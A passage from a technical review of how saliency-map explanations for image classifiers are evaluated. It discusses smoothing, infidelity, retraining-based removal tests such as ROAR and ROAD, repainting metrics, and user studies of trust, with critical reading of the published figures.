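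Yeh and colleagues illustrate how smoothing can help with a function of two inputs, *a* and *b*, that responds to one input at a time, alternating between them. At (20, 11.9), the function is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), as if *b* didn't matter. At (20, 12.1), the gradient is (0, 1). If *b* rises from 11.9 to 15.9, the function rises by 2, but the gradient map at the starting point predicts no change. Averaging the gradient over a wide neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

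The two-input network is the unfavourable case for GBP. Near (2, 1), every noisy copy has the same map, (1, 0), with the same error for $x_2$. So $C_1$ is 0, $C_2$ is 1, and averaging more copies leaves the infidelity at 0.125.

### Measured infidelity and max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues then measured both metrics on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 50 images for each result. For smoothing, they averaged 200 copies, each with uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel value. On MNIST, they tested the unmodified maps by replacing the image with a noisy black background. On all three datasets, they also tested maps multiplied by the image, this time blanking out random squares. They chose squares over scattered single pixels because removing a pixel loses little information when its neighbours remain.

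Each cell gives the value before and after smoothing, and lower is better throughout:

| | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | GBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maps as they are** | | | |
| MNIST, max-sensitivity | 0.86 → 0.23 | 0.77 → 0.22 | 0.85 → 0.23 |
| MNIST, infidelity | 4.12 → 1.84 | 2.75 → 1.52 | 4.13 → 1.84 |
| **Maps multiplied by the image** | | | |
| MNIST, max-sensitivity | 0.56 → 0.28 | 0.47 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.29 |
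| MNIST, infidelity | 2.38 → 1.89 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 2.38 → 1.88 |
| CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity | 1.15 → 1.15 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 1.18 → 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10, infidelity | 15.99 → 13.94 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 15.99 → 13.93 |
| ImageNet, max-sensitivity | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.93 → 0.48 | 1.09 → 0.41 |
| ImageNet, infidelity | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

They scaled every map to length 1 before measuring max-sensitivity, so the figures are comparable. Two unrelated maps would be about 1.41 apart. On the digits, smoothing reduced the distance for GBP from 0.85 to 0.23, equivalent to a rise in cosine similarity from roughly 0.64 to 0.97. GBP maps therefore changed a good deal between neighbouring images before smoothing, but hardly at all afterwards. The true maximum may be higher in each case, because they checked only 50 random neighbours.

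The infidelity results are less consistent. Smoothing cut GBP's infidelity on the digits by more than half for the unmodified maps and by about a fifth for maps multiplied by the image. It cut GBP's infidelity by an eighth on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the score was unchanged to two decimal places. Yeh and colleagues write that smoothing improved both metrics for every method on every dataset, but the table has two exceptions, GBP's infidelity on ImageNet and the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10. The improvements of 0.01 on ImageNet are also too small to rely on with 50 images.

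GBP and the gradient score almost exactly the same on the digits and on CIFAR-10, before and after smoothing, which is odd because the two methods treat negative signals so differently. Perhaps the change to the backward pass did not take effect in those two networks, so the "GBP" rows repeat the gradient rows. This is speculation, but it makes the ImageNet results, where the two methods clearly differ, more reliable evidence about GBP.

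On ImageNet, GBP had lower infidelity than the gradient even before smoothing, although randomization tests showed that it is largely insensitive to the layers that determine the class. To measure infidelity, Yeh and colleagues rescaled each map to fit the outputs as well as possible, then compared the map's total over a square with the fall in output when they blanked out that square. A map that mostly traces the object could score reasonably well on this test without depending much on the class.

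Optimizing maps directly for low infidelity reduced it further than smoothing did. On ImageNet, the optimized map had an infidelity of 0.04, against 0.15 for smoothed GBP, but it also had the highest max-sensitivity of any method, 1.33. The steadiest map was therefore not the most faithful, even under the definitions used by the researchers, who argue that stability and faithfulness can improve together.

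Changing the network lowered infidelity more than smoothing the map did. Yeh and colleagues repeated the digit experiment on a network trained to resist images altered to fool it. The gradient's infidelity was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for an ordinary network, and smoothing lowered it only to 0.35. However, values from different networks are not directly comparable, because a network whose output changes less will tend to have lower infidelity for any reasonable map.

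### Pictures the network never saw

Erasing pixels may lower a network's confidence only because the altered photograph is unlike the training images. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) altered randomly chosen pixels by deleting them, blurring them or replacing them with an average colour. In their examples, the classifier changed its answer even though the object was still clearly visible. When they altered the pixels that saliency maps had highlighted, some of the new answers were strange, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain".

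This is called the out-of-distribution problem, and Hooker and colleagues measured how large it can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to name the object, and the original network failed mainly because the pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

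A deletion curve mixes the effect of removing important pixels with the effect of distorting the image. If a map scatters its top pixels across the image, erasing them creates a speckled picture that may disrupt the network's prediction more than a single grey patch would. The distortion then improves the map's score.

### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove this effect by retraining. Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

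1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image, and rank the pixels of each image by score.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A larger drop in accuracy is supposed to mean a better map. Hooker and colleagues tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and GBP, each alone and in several averaged or squared versions, on ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector. In a companion test, they kept the top pixels and replaced the rest, so higher accuracy meant a better map. The tests required 540 altered data sets and 2,700 training runs.

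These are their ImageNet results for the GBP family, as percentages of test images that the retrained networks labelled correctly:

| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 30% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| GBP | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| Smoothed GBP | 71.3 | 70.5 | 70.0 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
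| SmoothGrad-Squared on GBP | 69.7 | 60.6 | 52.2 | 15.5 | 62.4 |
| VarGrad on GBP | 69.7 | 60.9 | 47.4 | 14.9 | 62.1 |

GBP mostly did worse than choosing pixels at random. Smoothing improved it at every level, on the bird and food datasets as well, but smoothed GBP beat the random ranking only at 10% and 30%, by about a point. This result is slightly more favorable than the paper's summary, in which plain averaging does no better than random.

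Averaging made the plain gradient perform worse. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels ranked highest from the bird photographs, accuracy was 38.1% for a random ranking, 56.1% for the gradient and 65.0% for SmoothGrad. The last figure is only 1.7 percentage points below the 66.7% reached by networks trained on intact photographs.

The sign of the scores probably explains much of why a ranking can be so much worse than chance. If four pixels score 5, −4, 0.1 and −0.2, removing the top half takes out the 5 and the 0.1 but leaves the −4, which may affect the network's output as much as the 5. Strongly negative pixels tend to lie on the object, next to the strongly positive ones, so the tenth of the picture left after removing the top 90% contains a lot of useful detail.

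The last two columns of the table fit this explanation. For GBP, the top tenth of the pixels alone gave 71.0% accuracy and the bottom tenth gave 70.4%, both well above the 63.5% for a random tenth. The uninformative pixels are in the middle of the ranking, where the scores are near zero.

Squaring removes the signs. When Hooker and colleagues squared single maps without averaging, all three basic methods moved from below the random ranking to slightly above it. Squaring alone therefore doesn't explain most of the gap to SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Squares can't cancel in the average, so scores build up over whole regions. A network can also predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, so retraining tests favour methods that remove solid regions.

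If this is right, ROAR rewards covering the whole object more than ranking its pixels correctly. Results from the test that keeps the top pixels also suggest this. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which scored clearly best when the top pixels were removed, came last when only the top 10% were kept, just below the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues thought this test distinguished poorly between methods because most of its scores are close together.

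### Objections to retraining

ROAR tests a retrained network, which may rely on different features from the network that the saliency map describes. For the earlier classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow. If ROAR replaces that snow with grey, the retrained network can learn the wolves' ears and muzzles instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that redundant information can keep accuracy up. They suggest watching for a sudden drop in accuracy as the share of removed pixels grows, which would mark the point where the last of the redundant information is gone.

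The researchers who introduced ROAR demonstrated it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the other 12 first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They concluded that retraining had correctly exposed this as the worst possible ranking. However, all 16 features share a common disturbance, and a linear model can use the 12 to estimate it and subtract it from the four, so the original model probably did depend on the 12. ROAR is better at finding features that carry information about the label than at finding those a particular model uses.

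Another objection is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned when it introduced the saliency method FullGrad and tested it with ROAR. If a map outlines a bird and the test paints the bird grey, the network can learn to recognize the grey silhouette.

In Hooker's tests on bird photographs, networks retrained without the 50% of pixels that GBP ranked highest were 55.5% accurate, and those retrained without the top 90% were 59.8% accurate. The second group had fewer original pixels to learn from, so the extra accuracy most likely came from the shape of the gaps left by the removed pixels.

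### Filling the gaps from their neighbours

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this leak can be very large. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks showing which pixels had been removed. With masks from smoothed Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for a standard network.

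They split the outcome of a retraining test into three terms. Let $C$ be the class, $x'$ the picture after the gaps are filled, and $B$ the pattern of gaps. With $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$ for the information that two things share,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid B) + I(B;C) - I(B;C \mid x')$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the pattern. The third cancels the second if the gaps can't be located in the filled picture. If every gap has the same flat colour, the network can detect the pattern perfectly, so the third term is zero and the score includes all the information leaked by the pattern.

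Rong and colleagues therefore fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each neighbour that shares a side has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, the researchers solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. A small network trained to detect filled pixels made almost no mistakes when the filling was a flat colour, but many more with this method.

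The new filling reversed the result for smoothing. They tested Integrated Gradients and its three averaged versions by removing the top pixels and retraining the network. With flat colour, smoothed Integrated Gradients came last of the four. The retrained network's accuracy stayed close to 75% with either 10% or 50% of the pixels removed, as one would expect if it was using the positions of the removed pixels to classify the images. With the neighbour filling, smoothed Integrated Gradients came first, followed by Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

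The new filling also made the rankings of eight methods more consistent. The correlation between the ranking from removing the top pixels first and the one from removing the bottom pixels first rose from −0.01 to 0.61. When the top pixels went first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary. They named the version without it Remove and Debias (ROAD), and it took less than 1% of the time needed with retraining. On larger food photographs, however, the new filling slightly reduced the agreement between the two removal orders unless they retrained the model.

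Their detailed results for smoothed GBP are not flattering. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after removing half of the pixels, with the neighbour filling and no retraining:

| | Top half removed | Bottom half removed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 45.6 | 81.0 |
| Smoothed GBP | 64.8 | 59.7 |

Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest should do more damage than removing those it ranks lowest. For smoothed GBP, the opposite was true at every removal level from 10% to 70%.

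The signs of the scores may again be the reason. An Integrated Gradients score estimates how much a pixel contributed compared with black, so removing a strongly negative pixel should help the prediction. A GBP score doesn't estimate contribution in this way, and a strongly negative pixel is often on the dark side of an edge. Squaring helped GBP in this test, although it had hurt Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared on GBP was among the best of the eight methods when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first.

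### Repainting instead of erasing

Cohen and colleagues replace the removed region with realistic content. For each photograph, they record the classifier's second-choice class, mask the 10% to 50% of the picture that the saliency map marks as most important, and have the image generator Stable Diffusion repaint that area as the second-choice class. If the map marked the region behind the original decision, the classifier should switch to its second choice. A switch to any other class counts as a failure, which excludes the "jigsaw puzzle" answers.

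Each switch gets a score between 0 and 1, based on a new map of the repainted picture for the second class. The score is the share of the new map's top pixels that lie either in the repainted area or among the top pixels of the original map for that class. It is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the switch.

On three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG and AlexNet), SmoothGrad scored best under deletion, blurring and average-colour filling, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad scored best under the repainting metric. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's top pixels are scattered across the image, so erasing them produces especially unnatural pictures and inflates its score. In some of their examples, erasing SmoothGrad's pixels changed the classifier's answer, but repainting them did not switch it to the classifier's second choice.

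They also measured how far each metric separates real saliency methods from a random map, on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric that can't tell them apart is presumably responding to the damage:

| | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

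Repainting separates them best on the convolutional networks, but simple blurring does slightly better on the transformer. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers cope better with unnatural images.

There is good evidence that repainting is more realistic, but the new ranking of methods may still be wrong. Stable Diffusion cannot repaint isolated pixels well, so Cohen and colleagues first shrink each map to blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Grad-CAM maps lose very little because they are already about that coarse, but SmoothGrad maps lose their fine detail. A solid region also gives the generator room to paint a convincing new object, whether or not the classifier used every part of that region. The metric may therefore favour coarse maps for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, much as flat-colour deletion may favour scattered ones. Cohen and colleagues did not test GBP.

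### Why the scores disagree

Hooker and colleagues found that plain averaging did not help Integrated Gradients but squared averaging helped greatly, while Rong and colleagues found almost the opposite. The way removed pixels are filled in explains only part of the difference. When Rong and colleagues used a flat colour and retrained the model, as in ROAR, ordinary Integrated Gradients already scored better than both squared variants on CIFAR-10. Their images were much smaller than Hooker's, and a map that works by covering whole objects may have less of an advantage when the object fills most of the frame.

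The same smoothed map can also score well on infidelity and poorly on removal tests, or the reverse, without either score being wrong. Infidelity on the digits was measured with changes across the whole image, so many small errors could add up or cancel, and averaging reduces such errors. Removal tests use only the pixel ranking, which averaging may not improve. On both kinds of test, averaging usually improves GBP or at least does no harm. Smoothed GBP still scores poorly, with an infidelity several times that of an optimized map and a pixel ranking that is often no better than chance.

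The scores also depend on the amount of noise. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius for the gradient on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. Ye and Farnia later analysed this same tension between stability and fidelity. A study that uses one noise level measures only one point on that curve, and the best level for one network may be much higher than the best level for another.

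The studies also averaged different numbers of noisy copies. Hooker and colleagues averaged 15 maps, and Rong and colleagues adopted their settings, while Yeh and colleagues averaged 200. For the rippled function described earlier, whose smoothed slope is 1, the mean of 15 samples has a standard error of 0.9, compared with 0.25 for 200. With 15 copies, the ranking of a pixel that behaved like this function would still depend largely on chance, so some of the weak results for plain averaging may be due to too few copies rather than a fault in the method.

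## Studies that ask people which map they trust

None of the faithfulness metrics involves the people who will read the maps. Several papers that introduce a saliency method or a new way of training networks therefore add a user study, and they usually report the result as a measure of trust. But the participants answered different questions. Some judged which of two networks was more reliable, which has a right answer. Others picked the map that best showed an object, which is a matter of opinion and may have nothing to do with the network.

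### Telling two networks apart by their maps

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Guided Backpropagation (GBP) with Guided Grad-CAM, the product of GBP and Grad-CAM maps, in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Both studies used two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and the older AlexNet, that had been further trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with labelled objects.

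The first study tested whether people could tell which object a map was for. The researchers chose photographs with exactly two labelled kinds of object and used four methods to make maps for 90 combinations of a photograph and a category. They showed the maps to 43 workers and asked, "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" Each map received nine answers, for a total of 810 per method. Workers were right 44.44% of the time with GBP, 53.33% with the deconvnet, and 61.23% with either Guided Grad-CAM or the deconvnet multiplied by Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues state that Guided Grad-CAM did best of the four, so one of the two identical figures may be a misprint.

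Guessing would give 50%, so GBP did worse than chance. Selvaraju and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. If all 810 answers were independent, the standard error would be under 2 percentage points and the GBP result would be unlikely to be luck. However, people who see the same map tend to make the same mistake. Treating only the 90 combinations as independent gives a standard error of about 5 points, which puts GBP roughly one standard error below chance. A result near chance is unsurprising for a method whose maps for two classes are nearly identical. The 17-point gain from Guided Grad-CAM is still more than twice its standard error.

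This study measured user performance, but on a narrow task. People shown a map that outlines the cat will answer "cat" whether or not the network used the outline.

In the second study, which was about trust, 54 workers saw one map from VGG-16, one from AlexNet and the category that both networks had predicted. They rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 meant equally reliable, 1 slightly more reliable and 2 clearly more reliable. VGG-16 was the better network, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. To keep the predictions from revealing this, Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, and they varied which network came first. VGG-16 received an average rating of +1.00 with GBP and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

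They then measured faithfulness by occlusion, which covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how much the class score changes. Over 2,510 photographs, they computed the rank correlation between these changes and each saliency map. A shorter paper by the same group puts the three results side by side:

| | GBP | Guided Grad-CAM | Value if the map told people or researchers nothing |
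|---|---|---|---|
| Category recognized | 44.44% | 61.23% | 50% |
| Reliability of VGG-16 relative to AlexNet | +1.00 | +1.27 | 0 |
| Rank correlation with occlusion | 0.168 | 0.261 | 0 |

Trust and faithfulness rose together, even though Selvaraju and colleagues expected a more faithful map to be harder to interpret. Multiplying by the Grad-CAM map probably explains both gains, because it removes highlights outside the region that supports the class. This makes the picture easier to read and brings it closer to the occlusion result. Grad-CAM alone had a correlation of 0.254 with that result, so the fine detail from GBP added only 0.007.

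The occlusion test also favours coarse maps. In their illustrations, Selvaraju and colleagues preferred to cover patches of 35 by 35 pixels, which are too large to reveal differences between neighbouring pixels. A fine-grained map would therefore correlate poorly with the result even if every detail in it were correct.

The paper gives neither the number of trust ratings nor their spread, so readers can't tell whether the difference of 0.27 in trust is more than chance. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the difference would be 1.4 standard errors with 54 independent ratings per method, but more than 5 with 810.

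It is also unclear whether +1.27 is a better answer than +1.00. The shorter paper describes +1.27 as a judgement that VGG-16 is "clearly" more reliable, but the score is closer to "slightly". The two networks differ by about 10 points in precision, so "slightly" may be the appropriate answer anyway. A higher score shows stronger trust in the better network, but that trust is not necessarily better calibrated.

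A more serious problem is that the study compared only one pair of networks. VGG-16 uses filters of 3 by 3 pixels, while the first layer of AlexNet uses filters of 11 by 11. Nie and colleagues' analysis suggests that small filters help GBP recover the photograph, so VGG-16 may simply have produced sharper maps. If so, workers who always trusted the sharper map would have chosen the better network without learning anything about its accuracy. A study with many pairs, including some in which the worse network gives the sharper maps, could test whether the maps help workers judge accuracy or whether workers just trust sharper maps.

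### Voting for the map that shows the object best

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), who introduced Grad-CAM++, compared it with Grad-CAM by asking 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning which method's maps they trusted more. The study used VGG-16 and 250 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of five classes.

For each photograph, participants saw a Grad-CAM map and a Grad-CAM++ map without knowing which was which. The researchers told them the class and asked them to choose the map that "best described the object in the image", or to answer "same". Each photograph counted for one point, divided in proportion to its 13 answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. Among answers that expressed a preference, about two thirds favoured Grad-CAM++.

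This result is good evidence that people found Grad-CAM++ maps more plausible, but only indirect evidence about trust. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the study as a test of which method "invoked more trust" in the network, but a participant could answer the question by comparing the map with the photograph, without considering the network.

The choice of photographs made trust even harder to measure. They came from the five classes that VGG-16 recognized best, with F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and missed objects) above 0.94. Since the network was nearly always right, the study could not show whether a map would make people trust a wrong answer less.

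In an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, a saliency map looked right even though the network's prediction was wrong. They made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog, after which VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, even though the network now gave that class a probability of less than one in a quadrillion. They presented this as a sign of robustness. Someone asked which map best described the cat would probably have approved of it too, with no warning that the network was wrong.

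The metrics in *Grad-CAM++* mostly matched the participants' choices. Average drop, the loss of confidence when the network sees only the highlighted regions, was 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. Grad-CAM++ also fitted the boxes around objects better. The one exception was on PASCAL VOC 2007, where masking raised the network's confidence less often with Grad-CAM++ (18.96% of cases) than with Grad-CAM (21.43%).

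This agreement is less impressive because the participants saw the same masked photographs that the network received for average drop. A heatmap that covers more of the object leaves more of it visible to people and the network, so both tests favour broad maps.

### Six maps and a "not sure" option

Wang and colleagues used a similar design to test SS-CAM, their noise-averaged version of Score-CAM. They showed maps from six methods for 250 photographs to ten people with no knowledge of the field. The photographs came from five ImageNet classes, this time chosen at random, and the network was again VGG-16.

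Participants chose the map that gave "a better visual explanation of the object in the image", without knowing which method had produced it, or answered "not sure". That made 2,500 answers, of which 8.84% were "not sure". The table gives the rest, along with the scores of the same methods on two metrics. Localization is the share of highlighting that falls inside the object's box:

| | Chosen by participants | Localization (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
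|---|---|---|---|
| SS-CAM, noise added to the masked image | 20.60% | 39.70% | 90.17% |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 16.84% | 40.13% | 90.92% |
| Score-CAM | 14.92% | 40.10% | 90.07% |
| SS-CAM, noise added to the feature map | 14.60% | 40.27% | 89.01% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.44% | 40.16% | 89.76% |
| Grad-CAM | 9.76% | 39.95% | 89.69% |

The most popular map had the worst localization score, and the two most popular maps had the two worst average drops. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between popularity and performance on average drop is −0.77. With only six methods, however, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten.

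The metrics also barely distinguish the methods. The localization scores span only 0.57 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues give no measure of their variability, so the most popular map may have ranked last by chance. It is safer to conclude that these metrics did not predict people's preferences than that people preferred less faithful maps.

Another difficulty is that the user study and these metrics used slightly different maps. Wang and colleagues averaged 35 noisy samples for the user study but only ten for the metrics. They also computed deletion and insertion scores, but only for one picture of a black-and-tan coonhound, which is weak evidence either way. The most popular method scored 29.94% on deletion, where lower is better, just behind Score-CAM at 28.29%. It scored 61.76% on insertion, where higher is better, behind both the other SS-CAM version at 70.02% and Smooth Grad-CAM++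 at 64.91%.

Noise averaging seemed to make maps more popular in two of three comparisons. Smooth Grad-CAM++ received more votes than Grad-CAM++, and the SS-CAM version with noisy images received more than Score-CAM, while the version with noisy feature maps received slightly fewer. However, each person can choose only one map, so two methods that produce similar maps can split the votes of people who like that style. Each can then end up behind a less popular style that only one method produces.

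The 2,500 answers came from only ten participants, who gave 250 each, so one person could have strongly affected the result. If one participant had chosen the same SS-CAM version every time, that version would have ranked first even if the other nine had chosen it only 12% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not report the results by participant, so readers cannot rule this out.

Wang and colleagues' table of metrics also casts doubt on the earlier results for Grad-CAM++. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the same type of network, they measured an average drop of 89.76% for Grad-CAM++ and 89.69% for Grad-CAM, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found 36.84% and 46.56%. The drops were much larger in the second experiment, and Grad-CAM++ no longer had an advantage. The most likely cause seems to be a difference in how the two groups prepared the masked photographs, but Wang and colleagues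 do not discuss it.

### Changing the network instead of the map

In the largest of these trust studies, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi kept the saliency method fixed and changed the network. They trained one network normally, a second adversarially, and a third adversarially with an added block that smooths its feature maps.

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small changes designed to fool it. With $L$ for the error on a picture $x$ with label $y$, $\theta$ for the weights and $\delta$ for the change, the aim is

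$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

For each training picture, the procedure searches for the change that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. For the networks in the user study, this change could alter each pixel value by at most $\epsilon = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

The smoothing block comes after the first convolutional or residual block. With $A$ for the feature maps at that point and $G_\sigma$ for a Gaussian blur over 3 by 3 positions, it computes

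$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times 1}(G_\sigma * A)$$

It blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals to preserve fine detail.

The smoothing block is part of the network that makes the predictions, so an ordinary gradient map is the exact gradient of the model in use and takes one backward pass to compute. Averaging maps over noisy copies of an image leaves the network unchanged, but it takes fifty passes and gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network that nobody uses. Adding the block requires training a new network, whose predictions and accuracy may differ from those of the old one, so the method cannot explain a decision that an existing network has already made.

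Bhusal and colleagues explain why smoothness should help using a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient map is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so a change in the picture can alter the map only by changing the slope $H'$. They obtain the limit

$$\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\|$$

The map is stable if the activation function's slope changes gradually and the weights are small. This stability limit does not apply to ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, and the networks in the experiments have many layers. The limit is therefore a reason to try the method, but it does not prove that the method works.

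They then recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The students rated gradient maps from three networks for ten pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and ten from CIFAR-10. Each student rated 60 maps in random order, without knowing which network each came from. For each map, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The sufficiency statement was that the map told them enough to see why the network chose its label. The trust statement read, "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification."

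At the end, they saw maps from the three networks side by side and chose the most comprehensible. The table gives their answers, with standard deviations for the ratings, and the researchers' own measurements. Where a cell has two values, they are for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| | Normal training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 ± 0.75 | 2.99 ± 0.93 | 3.33 ± 1.03 |
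| Trust rating | 2.02 ± 0.82 | 3.08 ± 0.90 | 3.14 ± 1.01 |
| Most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 89.9%, 90.9% | 79.9%, 80.5% | 80.3%, 80.8% |
| Accuracy on pictures altered to fool it | 9.5%, 4.8% | 67.7%, 54.3% | 66.8%, 53.9% |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.54, 0.49 | 0.74, 0.68 | 0.73, 0.67 |
| Relative output stability (lower is better) | 11.03, 2.33 | 13.12, 2.55 | 11.77, 2.54 |
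| Faithfulness by ROAD (higher is better) | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.21, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.24 |

Adversarial training raised trust by about one point. Smoothing raised it by only 0.06, although it raised sufficiency by 0.34 and made the maps much more popular in the side-by-side comparison. Even the highest average trust rating was close to the middle of the scale.

Bhusal and colleagues report that every difference is significant, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰, but it is unclear what they counted as one observation. For trust in the normal and adversarial networks, they report a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁹ from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired ratings. If they had averaged each student's ratings, the 65 resulting pairs could not have given a p-value below about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so they must have counted separate ratings from the same student. But 65 students rating 20 pictures should have given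 1,300 ratings per network. With that many ratings and the published averages and standard deviations, the F statistic for trust (a measure of how far the group averages differ) would be about 620, but they report 194.

Ratings by the same person or of the same picture are not independent. The jump from normal to adversarial training is large enough that this probably does not matter, but it could matter a great deal for the extra 0.06 from smoothing, which is tiny even if it is real.

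The metrics give no clear evidence that faithfulness caused the higher trust. Adversarial training slightly lowered the faithfulness score on Fashion-MNIST and raised it by 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Sparsity rose much more on both. Comparing ROAD scores across networks is also risky, because the networks may react differently when any pixels are removed. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that the students did not see, smoothing raised faithfulness from 0.13 to 0.19 for the gradient map but lowered it from 0.40 to 0.38 for Integrated Gradients.

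Stability gives a mixed picture. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the pictures, the maps from the normally trained network changed most and those from the smoothed network least. But the normal network had the best relative output stability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the class scores $S$ among nearby pictures with the same predicted label:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\big(M(x) - M(x')\big)/M(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|S(x) - S(x')\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

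Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make maps less stable in this sense. This may be partly due to the formula, which divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's score. Pixels with scores near zero can therefore dominate, and sparse maps have many of them. The formula also divides by the change in the class scores, which adversarial training is meant to keep small. Both divisions could make adversarially trained networks look worse even if their maps changed no more than those of other networks.

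Students expressed the least trust in the classifications of the network that was most accurate on ordinary pictures. Its error rate on those pictures was about 10%, compared with about 20% for the other two networks. On pictures altered to fool the network, it made far more errors than the other two. Whether the students' trust was well calibrated therefore depends on which kind of picture the network will be used on, and the question they were asked did not mention either kind.

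Participants' written comments suggest that they mostly judged the maps by how they looked. They called the normal network's maps "too noisy" and wrote "better matches the object" about the smoothed network's. All three sets of maps were exact gradients of their own networks, so the speckled maps may have accurately described a network with a speckled gradient. The study did not include a network with smoothing but no adversarial training, or SmoothGrad maps of the normal network, so it cannot show whether people would trust smoothing in the network more than averaging afterwards.

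### What a trust rating measures

A low trust rating can be a sign that a map has worked, by revealing a flaw in the model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search. The model did well on other pictures from the search but was only 82% accurate on a more general test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the researchers checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, while keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90% and the maps highlighted features such as white coats and stethoscopes instead.

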